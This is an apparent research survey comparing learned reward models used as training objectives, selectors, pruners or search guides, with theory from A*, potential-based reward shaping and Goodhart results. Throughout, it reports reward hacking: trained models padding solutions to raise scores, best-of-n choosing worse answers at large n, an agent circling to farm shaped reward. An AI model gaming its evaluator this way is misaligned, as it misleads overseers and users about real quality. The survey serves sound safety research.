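# Learned models of human judgement as search guides or as objectives: which design is exploited less

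## Four places to put a learned model of human judgement

A learned evaluator is a model trained on recorded human judgements to score things no person has looked at yet, such as an answer to a question, a step in a calculation or a plan for a robot arm. A high score predicts that people would approve. Research papers call these models reward models, preference models or verifiers. Developers build them because AI systems need far more judgements than people have time to give.

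The evaluator only approximates human judgement, and its mistakes matter more in some uses than in others. A developer can train another AI system to earn high scores, or leave that system unchanged, have it produce many candidates, and use the scores to search among them. The question is whether and when searching exploits the evaluator's mistakes less than training does.

When a learned model of human judgement is used as an evaluator, its placement, meaning the role its score has in the system, matters more for exploitation than the timing of its use. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts the uses of such models by timing: during training, while a system produces its output, or afterwards, when it revises the output. But two methods that both run while the system is answering can differ completely in whether the score determines the result. The evaluator can be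 an objective, a selector, a pruner, or a guide with a separate test, and a single example can illustrate all four.

### Training an evaluator on pairs of answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short program that adds up the expenses in a bank file, month by month. The assistant, a language model, can draft many different answers to this request. To train an evaluator, developers show people two drafts at a time and record which one they choose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their survey gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person chose the Ramaphosa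 answer.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95. Training adjusts the evaluator to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number.

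The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 8 means nothing by itself. Adding 100 to every answer's score would leave the evaluator's fit to the data unchanged. The formula also assumes that everyone who compared answers has the same tastes, which is false for a dataset like PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

Suppose the people who compared programs rarely ran them and tended to choose the draft with the longer, more confident explanation, and the evaluator learned this preference. It gives 1 point to a plain draft that works and 2 points to a polished draft with a bug that drops the last day of every month.

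### The evaluator as objective

In the objective placement, a policy (the model that produces the answers) trains to maximise the evaluator's score. For language models the standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. The result is the base policy.
2. People compare pairs of model answers, and the developers fit an evaluator to the comparisons.
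3. The policy answers a large number of prompts, the evaluator scores each answer, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

Most versions subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the base policy, measured by KL divergence. Each answer has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and one nat (its unit) if every answer the new policy gives is about 2.7 times as likely as before.

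Here the score decides the direction of every update, and so which answers the assistant will produce at all. The bonus for confident explanations acts on every prompt in training, even those unlike any prompt for which people compared answers. After enough updates, the assistant may explain everything confidently and at length but write programs no better than before. The policy can also drift towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data, where nobody had checked the evaluator's scores. Liu and colleagues regard this shift as central to the problem, because an evaluator that is accurate on the old distribution of answers may not be accurate on the new one.

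*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of evaluators for reasoning, reports that several research groups found this in mathematics. Models trained this way padded their solutions with correct but needless steps, or cut them to very few steps, and scored higher without becoming more accurate. The evaluator is no longer running when a user sees such an answer, but its mistake is in the policy's weights, and removing it requires retraining.

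### The evaluator as selector

Using the learned model as a selector does not change the policy's weights. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n finished answers from the base policy, scores each one with the learned model, and returns the one with the highest score.

The score now decides which of n existing drafts the user gets. If the pool contains both the plain program and the polished one, the polished one scores higher and the user gets the program with the bug. But the evaluator can only select from drafts that the base policy wrote without reference to any score, and with four drafts, the selected one is nearly always ordinary.

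With a thousand drafts, this protection weakens. The pool contains odd answers that the base policy writes once in a thousand times, and the evaluator's training data may have included nothing similar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, attribute the problem to such answers, because the scores track quality on typical answers and a larger n brings in more atypical ones.

A selector can also choose lower-scoring drafts some of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n alongside the ordinary kind. In soft best-of-n, the system picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the draft's score. With three drafts scored 1, 2 and 3, each has the same chance at λ = 0. The top draft wins about 67 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99 per cent at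 λ = 5, and as λ grows without limit the method becomes plain best-of-n. Raising λ moves the system from gentle search to hard search and makes it rely more on the top-scoring draft actually being the best.

### The evaluator as pruner

Finishing a thousand answers in order to discard 999 is wasteful. A pruner scores unfinished ones and drops the weak early. Beam search is the common form:

1. The base policy writes several openings.
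2. The evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the best few.
3. The policy extends each survivor in several ways, and scoring and cutting repeat until the answers are complete.
4. The system returns the finished answer with the highest score.

Beam search never returns to a partial answer it has discarded. Other kinds of tree search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, keep the whole tree of partial answers in memory, so they can return to a neglected branch when the favoured ones turn out worse than expected.

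Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, used an ordinary preference evaluator to prune unfinished answers. Their system starts a very large batch of answers on one graphics processor. Whenever memory is about to run out, it scores the unfinished answers and stops a fixed fraction of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. In one example, where the prompt asks for help breaking into a bank account, a refusal scored 2.92 when partly written and 8.19 when complete. A compliant answer scored −1.88 and then −0.50, so the early ranking matched the final one. In a test with 1,000 answers to a prompt, an ideal score cut-off applied at 256 tokens (word fragments) would have avoided generating about 85 per cent of the text and still kept the answer that eventually scored highest, though no real system knows the ideal cut-off in advance.

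Pruning adds a kind of error that a selector does not have, because it scores partial answers with evaluators that developers normally train on complete ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured the correlation between partial and final scores on 50 prompts and found it was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. Early cuts are therefore the least reliable, and beam search cannot reverse them.

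Training the evaluator on partial answers does not remove the difficulty. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two small constructions. In one, the training data contain three comparisons. The best answer beats a runner-up, and the runner-up beats two bad answers that begin exactly as the best one does. The shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so an evaluator trained on these openings scores it below the runner-up's, and a search that keeps only the top-scoring opening discards the best answer.

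The other construction uses a value model, which predicts how well a partial answer will end on average if the base policy finishes it. Suppose one opening leads half the time to an answer worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, while a rival opening always leads to an answer worth 4. The value model correctly scores the first opening 0 and the rival 4, so the pruner drops the first opening and loses the answer worth 6. The loss comes from using an average to decide whether to look further, when a search needs only one good ending. Strictly, this is not exploitation, because nothing received a high score it didn't deserve. But it also lowers the true quality of the result, so an experiment that records only final quality cannot distinguish it from exploitation.

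In the expenses program example, a pruner may drop the plain draft after its first lines because another draft opens with a confident paragraph. The same evaluator usually also chooses among the finished drafts, so any quality it overrates can help a draft twice.

### The evaluator as guide with a separate test

Suppose instead that the developer has a bank file and knows its monthly totals. The assistant drafts fifty programs, the evaluator ranks them, and the system runs them on the file in that order until one gives the right totals. The user receives that program.

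The score decides only the order in which the search tests the drafts. The polished but buggy program is tested first and fails, which takes a second of computing. An error in the evaluator can waste effort, or make the search fail if the budget runs out before the plain draft is tested, but it cannot make the buggy program pass. This protection disappears if the developer adds a fallback that returns the top-scored draft whenever nothing passes, because the evaluator then selects the output again on those hard requests.

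*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on 398 prompts. A picker ranks the images for each prompt, and a separate judge determines whether an image is correct. With a perfect picker, which returns a correct image whenever the pool contains one, it took about 7.5 images from the original generator to match one from the trained version. With deployable pickers choosing from the same pool, 32 images were not enough. The training reward was an automatic object detector, not a model of human judgement, so the results are limited evidence about exploitation by training. They do show how much a picker can lose by missing correct images that a reliable test would find.

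The study also shows two limits of a separate test. First, the test must not share the evaluator's mistakes. When people judged the images, the best of 16 scored 5.5 points below the trained generator in one check and 6.5 in another. An automatic judge of the same type as the picker found no gap, because it accepted more of the picker's errors. Second, a test can only pass candidates that the base policy produces. On prompts that asked for one object in a particular position relative to another, a person looking through eight images from the untrained generator found a correct one for only 52 per cent of prompts, against 92 per cent for a single image from the trained generator.

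### What counts as exploitation, and how to measure it

The evaluator's score is an answer's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average out to zero over all answers, a search or a training run ends up at the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score very high because of a large error in its favour. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

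Exploitation is the part of a rise in the evaluator's score that comes from such errors, with no matching rise in true quality. To measure it, an experimenter increases a setting such as the beam width, the number of training steps or n, and plots the evaluator's score and a true score against it. The evaluator's score keeps rising, while the true score typically rises more slowly, then levels off and falls.

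The gap between the curves is exploitation, even while both are rising. Khalaf and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which reward hacking begins only where the true score starts to fall, a point they call the hacking threshold. In their analysis, the true score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Yu and colleagues measured this rise and fall. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and used an evaluator from the OpenAssistant project to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen final answers peaked at 79.3 per cent and had fallen to 71.5 per cent at 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar-looking answers from the evaluator's score,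 accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers was 81.1 per cent, so the pool still contained correct answers that the unmodified evaluator had not chosen.

The true score must come from a source other than the evaluator. For mathematics, it can be the known answer. For open-ended requests, experimenters may pay people to judge the results or use a larger "gold" model in their place, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A best-of-n test with a gold model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why the evaluator's own scores are no evidence of success. Of the three evaluators compared, the plain Bradley–Terry one gave its selections the highest scores, but the gold model rated those selections lowest.

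The choice of metric can also change whether best-of-n is considered optimal. Earlier theory found it suboptimal on average quality. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure how often the selected answer wins a pairwise comparison, and find that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal under mild conditions. It is still open to reward hacking if n is badly chosen.

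### Preference and correctness

Much of the evidence on search comes from work on reasoning, where researchers usually train the evaluator on whether a solution is correct rather than on which of two answers someone preferred. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. The step labels can come from people who mark each step right or wrong, or from automatic estimates of how often a model reaches the correct answer when it continues from that step.

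A correctness evaluator can only go wrong by mispredicting a fact. A preference evaluator can mispredict people's choices, but it can also go wrong when it predicts them perfectly, because the people may have been mistaken. The score of 2 for the buggy program may accurately predict what a hurried reader would choose, in which case more comparisons from hurried readers would not correct it.

The two types also differ in whether outputs can be tested without the evaluator. Where correctness is checkable, a developer can often write a checker, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with the known answer, and use the evaluator only as a guide. Liu and colleagues note that such checks do not capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style. For those qualities, the only separate test may be to ask people again, which is the expense the evaluator was meant to avoid. Using the evaluator only as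 a guide best contains its errors, but this is easiest to do for tasks that least need human judgement.

Results on correctness evaluators are still relevant, because searching against an imperfect score works the same way in both cases. In the reasoning survey by Liu and colleagues, process reward models often help when they select or steer solutions, but they have a less clear advantage as objectives for reinforcement learning, where they can lead to severe reward hacking. This pattern favours search, but it is only suggestive because the survey summarises many separate studies with different evaluators, tasks and amounts of optimisation.

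### Two comparisons

A cleaner answer requires testing the same evaluator in several placements, with the base policy and tasks held fixed. If the true score falls less when the evaluator selects outputs than when it is the training objective, placement may be the cause. But best-of-4 selection also optimizes the evaluator's score much less than a long training run does, so a selector may look safe only because it was used for so little optimization.

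We therefore need to compare results within one placement at different strengths of search, with n from 1 to several hundred, λ from gentle to hard, and the beam from narrow to wide. If a selector fails at high n in the same way that a trained policy fails after many updates, then search strength explains much of what looked like an effect of placement.

Comparing the two requires a common scale for optimisation strength, and no scale is perfect. KL divergence is the traditional choice, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. Another option is to bring both systems to the same evaluator score and see which has the higher true quality. Bhatnagar instead matches them on accuracy and counts how many samples from the untrained model are equivalent to one from the trained model. This is useful to developers who have to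 pay for computing, but it does not separate exploitation from ordinary failure to find a good candidate.

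## What theory says when a separate test decides success

The mathematical case for using an evaluator only as a guide is older than language models. It comes from path-finding, reinforcement learning and automated theorem proving, where researchers use rough estimates to direct a search whose result they can check exactly. Most of those estimates predict distance or progress rather than human approval, but the proofs rarely depend on where an estimate came from, so most of them also apply to a learned evaluator that makes mistakes.

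### Heuristic search with an exact goal test

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a graph, meaning a set of points joined by steps that each have a cost. It relies on a heuristic, a function h(n) that estimates the remaining cost from point n to the goal. If g(n) is the cost of the best route so far from the start to n, A* works like this:

1. Keep a list of points to explore, beginning with the start.
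2. Take from the list the point with the lowest g(n) + h(n).
3. If that point is the goal, stop and return the route. Otherwise add the points one step beyond it to the list and go back to step 2.

Greedy best-first search is the same except that it ranks points by h(n) alone. Both algorithms use the heuristic only in step 2. The check in step 3 compares the point with the goal without using h, so no error in the heuristic can make a wrong point count as the goal.

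A small graph shows what such errors do cost. From the start S, steps lead to A (cost 4), B (cost 5) and D (cost 1). The goal G is 8 from A and 5 from B, and D is a dead end, so the cheapest route goes through B and costs 10. Suppose a learned heuristic gives these estimates:

| Point | g, cost from S | True cost to G | h, estimate | g + h | g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
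| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| D | 1 | no route | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D's estimate of 0 is badly wrong, since 0 is the value for a point already at the goal. A* explores D first, which wastes one check because D is neither the goal nor a way onward. It then explores A, which adds the goal to the list with a total of 12. B's total of 9 is lower, so A* explores B next, finds the route with a total of 10 and returns it. A selector that returned the point with the best estimate would have returned D.

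An estimate that is too high can do more lasting damage. If h(B) were 9 instead of 4, B's total would be 14, so A* would take the goal at 12 and stop. The route would still reach G, but its cost would be 2 higher than necessary. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is called admissible, and Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) note in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** that this property guarantees a lowest-cost route.

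The guarantee weakens gradually as the overestimates grow. If the heuristic overestimates by at most e, A* finds a route that costs at most e more than the cheapest one. This assumes that the heuristic is zero at the goal and that A* can revisit a point after finding a cheaper way there. Until A* stops, its list always holds some point on a cheapest route, with the correct cost so far. That point's total is at most the optimal cost plus e, so A* takes it before any route to the goal that costs more than that. In the example, the overestimate was 4 and the loss was 2.

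The argument uses only the estimates along a shortest route, so overestimates elsewhere don't affect the length of the route found. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (2022) uses a similar bound for a version of A* that never revisits points, and examines how much training data would guarantee a small loss on new problems. Its worst-case margin scales as n/√N, for a graph with n points and N training problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a graph of 1,000 points would need 100 million training problems to reduce the margin to a tenth of the largest possible loss. Learned heuristics may do far better in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

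A* can be slow, because it has to rule out every route that might be cheaper. Weighted A* ranks points by g(n) + W·h(n), with W above 1. As *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains, this makes points near the goal more attractive and usually finds a solution much sooner. If the heuristic is admissible, the route costs at most W times the optimum. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality*, go through the proof line by line. Let n be the point on a cheapest route that is on the list, let d(n) be its true remaining cost, and let C_opt be the optimal cost. Then:

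g(n) + W·h(n) ≤ g(n) + W·d(n) ≤ W·(g(n) + d(n)) = W·C_opt

The first inequality holds because the heuristic is admissible, and the second because W is at least 1. Weighted A* always selects the node with the lowest total, so the goal's total is at most W·C_opt when it is selected. The goal's total is the cost of the route found, so that cost is also at most W·C_opt. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) extends the argument to searches that start from both ends.

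In the small graph with W = 2, the search selects the goal, with priority 12, before B, with priority 13. It returns a route with a cost of 12, while the bound allows up to 20. Solutions are usually much closer to optimal than the bound requires. Holte and colleagues ran weighted A* on 568 benchmark planning problems with six heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the heuristics, three quarters of the solutions at every weight were less than 15 per cent above the optimal cost.

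Those heuristics were all admissible, but learned ones usually are not. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) reports that the neural-network heuristic DeepCubeA uses to solve the Rubik's Cube is inadmissible, and that the system's weighted search finds longer solutions than necessary. The heuristic's errors add turns, but they can't make an unsolved cube count as solved, because the test for success doesn't use the heuristic. If a heuristic overestimates by at most a factor of k, the same algebra gives a bound of k·W times the optimum. For a neural network on new inputs, however, k is unknown.

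Researchers have tried to restore the guarantee in several ways. Futuhi and Sturtevant penalise overestimates during training and get a nearly admissible heuristic for the Rubik's Cube. *LeanPlan* (2026) requires a proof of admissibility instead, because nearly admissible heuristics can still overestimate. A language model writes the heuristic and an agent supplies the proof. The kernel of Lean, a small program that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects the proof, regardless of whether the agent reports success.

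Focal search can use a guide that may be wrong in any way. An admissible heuristic first selects the points whose estimated total costs are within a factor W of the lowest on the list, and the unreliable guide then chooses only among those. *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the route still costs at most W times the lowest possible, and that inadmissible guides are often the better estimators. A planner could use a learned model of human judgement as that guide, with a limit set in advance on how much the model's mistakes could add to the cost of the route.

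### Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In path-finding, the heuristic does not change the goal. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because developers often put guidance into the reward itself. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly, so developers add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent then trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the bonus, but is still judged on R alone.

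Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and gave no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward when it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

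Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and any other step gives −1. With a bonus of 3 for each forward step, the agent gets 2 for going forward and −1 for going back, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough gets more total reward than one that goes to the goal.

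The remedy is to charge for losing ground exactly what the agent earned for gaining it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give every state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any estimate of how promising the state is, and set the bonus for moving from s to s′ to:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward step still earns 2, but a backward step now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

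The general proof adds up the bonuses along a path, each with its discount. For three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If Φ is bounded, the remaining γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot change its starting state, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total, and the policy that was best under R is still best.

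This holds even if Φ is absurd, such as 100 for a ditch beside the road and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, riding into the ditch earns a reward of 99. Each further step in the ditch brings a penalty of 1, and the discounted penalties for staying there forever total exactly 99. The agent may waste a lot of training time finding this out, but the ditch never becomes the best place to be.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A developer who simply adds an evaluator's score to the reward at each step therefore lacks this protection.

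For simple learners that store a separate value for each state and action, shaping with Φ is equivalent to starting those values at Φ. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) attributes this result to Wiewiora and notes that it depends on how the agent chooses actions. On this reading, mistakes in Φ are mistakes in the starting values, which experience of the real reward can correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes methods in which people's advice leaves the reward unchanged and affects only the actions an agent tries. This idea is related to some of the TAMER experiments on learning from human feedback.

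The theorem has conditions that are easy to break. When a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the last term does not shrink to zero, so developers usually set Φ to zero in every final state. If a developer forgets this while training a language model without discounting, and uses the evaluator's score for the partial answer as Φ, the bonuses add up to the score of the finished answer minus the fixed score of an empty answer. Training then rewards the policy for raising the evaluator's score, which makes the evaluator an objective instead of a guide.

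Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation still works when potentials change during training, if each bonus uses the potential at the time the agent left one state and the potential at the time it reached the next. Bahrpeyma warns that systems lose this guarantee if they store old experience and later recompute only half of the bonus.

### Proof search with a value model

Formal mathematics has perhaps the strictest separate test available. A proof in Lean is a program, and the compiler accepts it only if every step follows. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained language models to write such proofs and to repair failed ones using the compiler's error messages. The attempts form a tree. The root is the problem, from which the model can write a new proof, and each failed attempt is a node from which it can try a repair.

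A value model gives each node a score V, and the system samples the next node with probability proportional to e^V, the same formula as soft best-of-n with λ = 1. Li and colleagues trained the value model on pairs, much as developers train a preference evaluator, but without human comparisons. They ranked later attempts above earlier ones on any path that ended in a proof, and ranked the root above any attempt whose repairs had failed.

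On one problem from the 1971 Putnam competition, guided search found a proof after expanding 5 nodes, while a search that picked nodes at random needed 45. The value model scored the root above the failed attempts directly below it, so the guided search spent more of its effort on new proofs than on repairs.

That result comes from a single problem chosen as an illustration, and the average gain is much smaller. With 256 attempts per problem, the larger of two provers solved 110 of 660 Putnam problems using the value model and 104 using random choice. With 64 attempts, it solved 63 either way. At 256 attempts, guidance raised the smaller prover's total from 21 to 25, but on a set of undergraduate textbook problems its score fell slightly with guidance, from 15.6 to 15.4 per cent. Much larger systems solve most of the Putnam set, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing guided with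 unguided search.

The compiler applied the same standard to the 104 proofs it accepted from the random search and the 110 it accepted from the guided one, so the size of the gain does not affect the proofs' validity. This matters for exploitation because a bad value model would have led to fewer proofs without letting false ones through.

### Pruning can remove every good answer

These guarantees assume that the search can return to a candidate it passed over. A* kept A and B on its list while it examined D. Li and colleagues' system gives every node some chance of selection, so with enough time it will return to nodes that the value model scored too low.

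A search that prunes loses this protection. On the small graph, a beam search that keeps one point at a time would keep D, discard A and B, and reach a dead end. The same error made A* do one extra check, but it leaves the beam search with no route to the goal. An exact goal test doesn't help, because the search never reaches the goal. The risk also grows with depth. If each cut has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a good branch, and the cuts are independent, the chance that a good branch survives 20 cuts is about 36 per cent. The constructions by Rashid and colleagues showed that even an accurate value model does not remove this danger.

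A search that fails this way returns nothing, so the developer at least knows to widen the beam or go back to the discarded branches.

### With a limited budget, the guide chooses among passing answers

When the number of tests is limited, a bad guide can delay success until the tests run out. Suppose five of the fifty draft programs for adding up expenses would pass the test. The first passing draft comes up after 8.5 tests on average in random order, and on the 46th test in the worst possible order. If the developer can run only 20 tests, random order fails about 7 per cent of the time and the worst order always fails, so a sufficiently misleading evaluator is worse than none.

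The budget also lets the guide influence which solution a successful search returns. On the small graph, routes costing 10 and 12 both pass the goal test, but weighted A* returned the one costing 12 because the heuristic led the search to that route first. Similarly, the shaping theorem establishes which policy is best but not which one an agent will have reached when training stops. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which adding a constant to Φ changed a deep-learning agent's performance, although in theory it should make no difference.

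If a system drafts all its candidates in advance, testing them in the evaluator's order and returning the first that passes gives exactly the same result as discarding every failing draft and running best-of-n on the rest. The evaluator therefore still chooses among the passing drafts, which can differ in any quality the test does not measure. Suppose two of the expenses programs produce the right totals, but one also overwrites the original bank file. If that program comes with the more confident explanation, the evaluator scores it higher and the user gets it. The test limits exploitation to the qualities it does not measure, but those may be the ones that matter most.

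How much the guide's preference among passing answers matters depends on the task. In formal mathematics it is nearly harmless, because any valid proof establishes the theorem. In path-finding, the algorithm tracks the length of a path as well as whether it reaches the goal, so bounds on length limit the damage. Most practical tests have no such bound. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting several passing answers and choosing among them on other grounds, though this makes the search longer.

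### A weak test is open to exploitation too

The test itself may have errors, and search will find wrong programs that pass because of them. Suppose that a wrong program has a 1 per cent chance of passing because the bank file used for testing contains no awkward dates. If half of all drafts are correct, only about 1 per cent of the programs that pass are wrong. If the task is hard and only one draft in a thousand is correct, about 10 out of every 11 passing programs are wrong. If the base policy cannot do the task at all, any pass is a false success, and generating 300 drafts instead of one raises the chance of at least one pass from 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

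These figures assume that the order in which programs are tested is unrelated to the test's errors. If the evaluator gives high scores to wrong programs that pass the test, those programs will be tested earlier and the share of false successes will rise.

Weak tests are common even where engineers write them with care. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Potential-based shaping would preserve the best policy under each of those rewards, including any bad behaviour the flaws encourage. Li and colleagues say it is unclear how well their own method would carry over from an exact compiler to weaker or noisier checks.

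### For many human values there is no separate test

All of these results assume a goal, reward or proof checker that is independent of the guide. Najar and Chetouani observe that it is often hard to design an evaluation function that anticipates every aspect of a real task. In RLHF, the learned evaluator usually replaces the task reward, and Bahrpeyma notes that the shaping theorem then does not apply, because there is no original reward whose best policy it could preserve.

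Software can check the length of a condolence letter and the spelling of the names in it, but not whether the letter is kind. If the developer accepts any letter that the evaluator scores above some threshold, the evaluator is also the test, so the test shares all of its mistakes. A second evaluator trained on the same comparisons is only a slightly better test.

The remaining option is to have a person read the letters in the evaluator's order and stop at the first good one. This is a real separate test, and it may be practical for a shortlist of five. But the reader never sees the other forty-five, so the evaluator's ranking has already ruled out most of the letters. The reader may also have the same weaknesses as the people whose choices trained the evaluator. If they all tend to mistake fluency for sympathy, the top-ranked letters will be the ones the reader is most likely to accept for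 the wrong reason.

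## What theory says when the evaluator picks the winner

A system that drafts a hundred condolence letters will usually send the one its evaluator scores highest. Picking the highest-scored draft is a way of maximising the score, and much of the theory of training against an imperfect reward also applies to it. Selection and training differ mainly in which of the evaluator's mistakes they exploit.

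### Selection as optimisation

Line up every answer the base policy could give in order of score, with each answer taking up space in proportion to its probability. Let u be an answer's position in the line, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n drafts lands below u only when all n drafts do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability:

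n·uⁿ⁻¹

When the evaluator picks the best of 16 drafts, an answer at the very top of its ranking becomes 16 times as likely as it would be in a single draft, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A training run that changed the probabilities by the same factors would give users the same distribution of answers.

The factor also shows how far selection moves from the base policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so:

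KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 0.6 nats for 4 drafts, 1.8 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. For long texts, where any particular answer is very improbable, the formula is almost exact.

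The formula does not depend on how good the evaluator is, so an evaluator with meaningless scores would move the distribution as far as a perfect one. Whether the movement helps depends on the errors in the scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the evaluator's score for each draft is the draft's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft has an average score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the winning draft's true quality is on average only half its score, or about 1.8.

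| Drafts | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner | True quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimiser's curse. It is the same effect as the winner's curse in auctions. A developer who knows the two variances can correct the forecast by halving every score, but this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the user gets the same draft.

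The share of the winning score that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores, so it shrinks as the errors grow. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of 7.9 and an average true quality of 0.8. But as long as the errors are independent and normal, the winner's average true quality still rises with n, however large the errors are.

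### When more selection lowers true quality

The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest error is then typically about 12 among 100 drafts and 120 among 10,000, while the best true quality rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. With 10,000 drafts, the winner is nearly always the draft with the largest error. Since the errors are independent of quality, that draft is on average no better than one picked at random.

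*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two contrasting results for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. Both assume that error and quality are independent. If the error is light-tailed, meaning here that very large values become rare faster than under any exponential distribution, raising the threshold increases the average quality of the accepted answers without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average approaches that of the base policy as the threshold rises.

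Kwa and his co-authors investigated which case applies in practice by examining the scores that two open evaluators gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing large enough to matter. This is mildly reassuring about the size of the errors, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably untrue of real evaluators.

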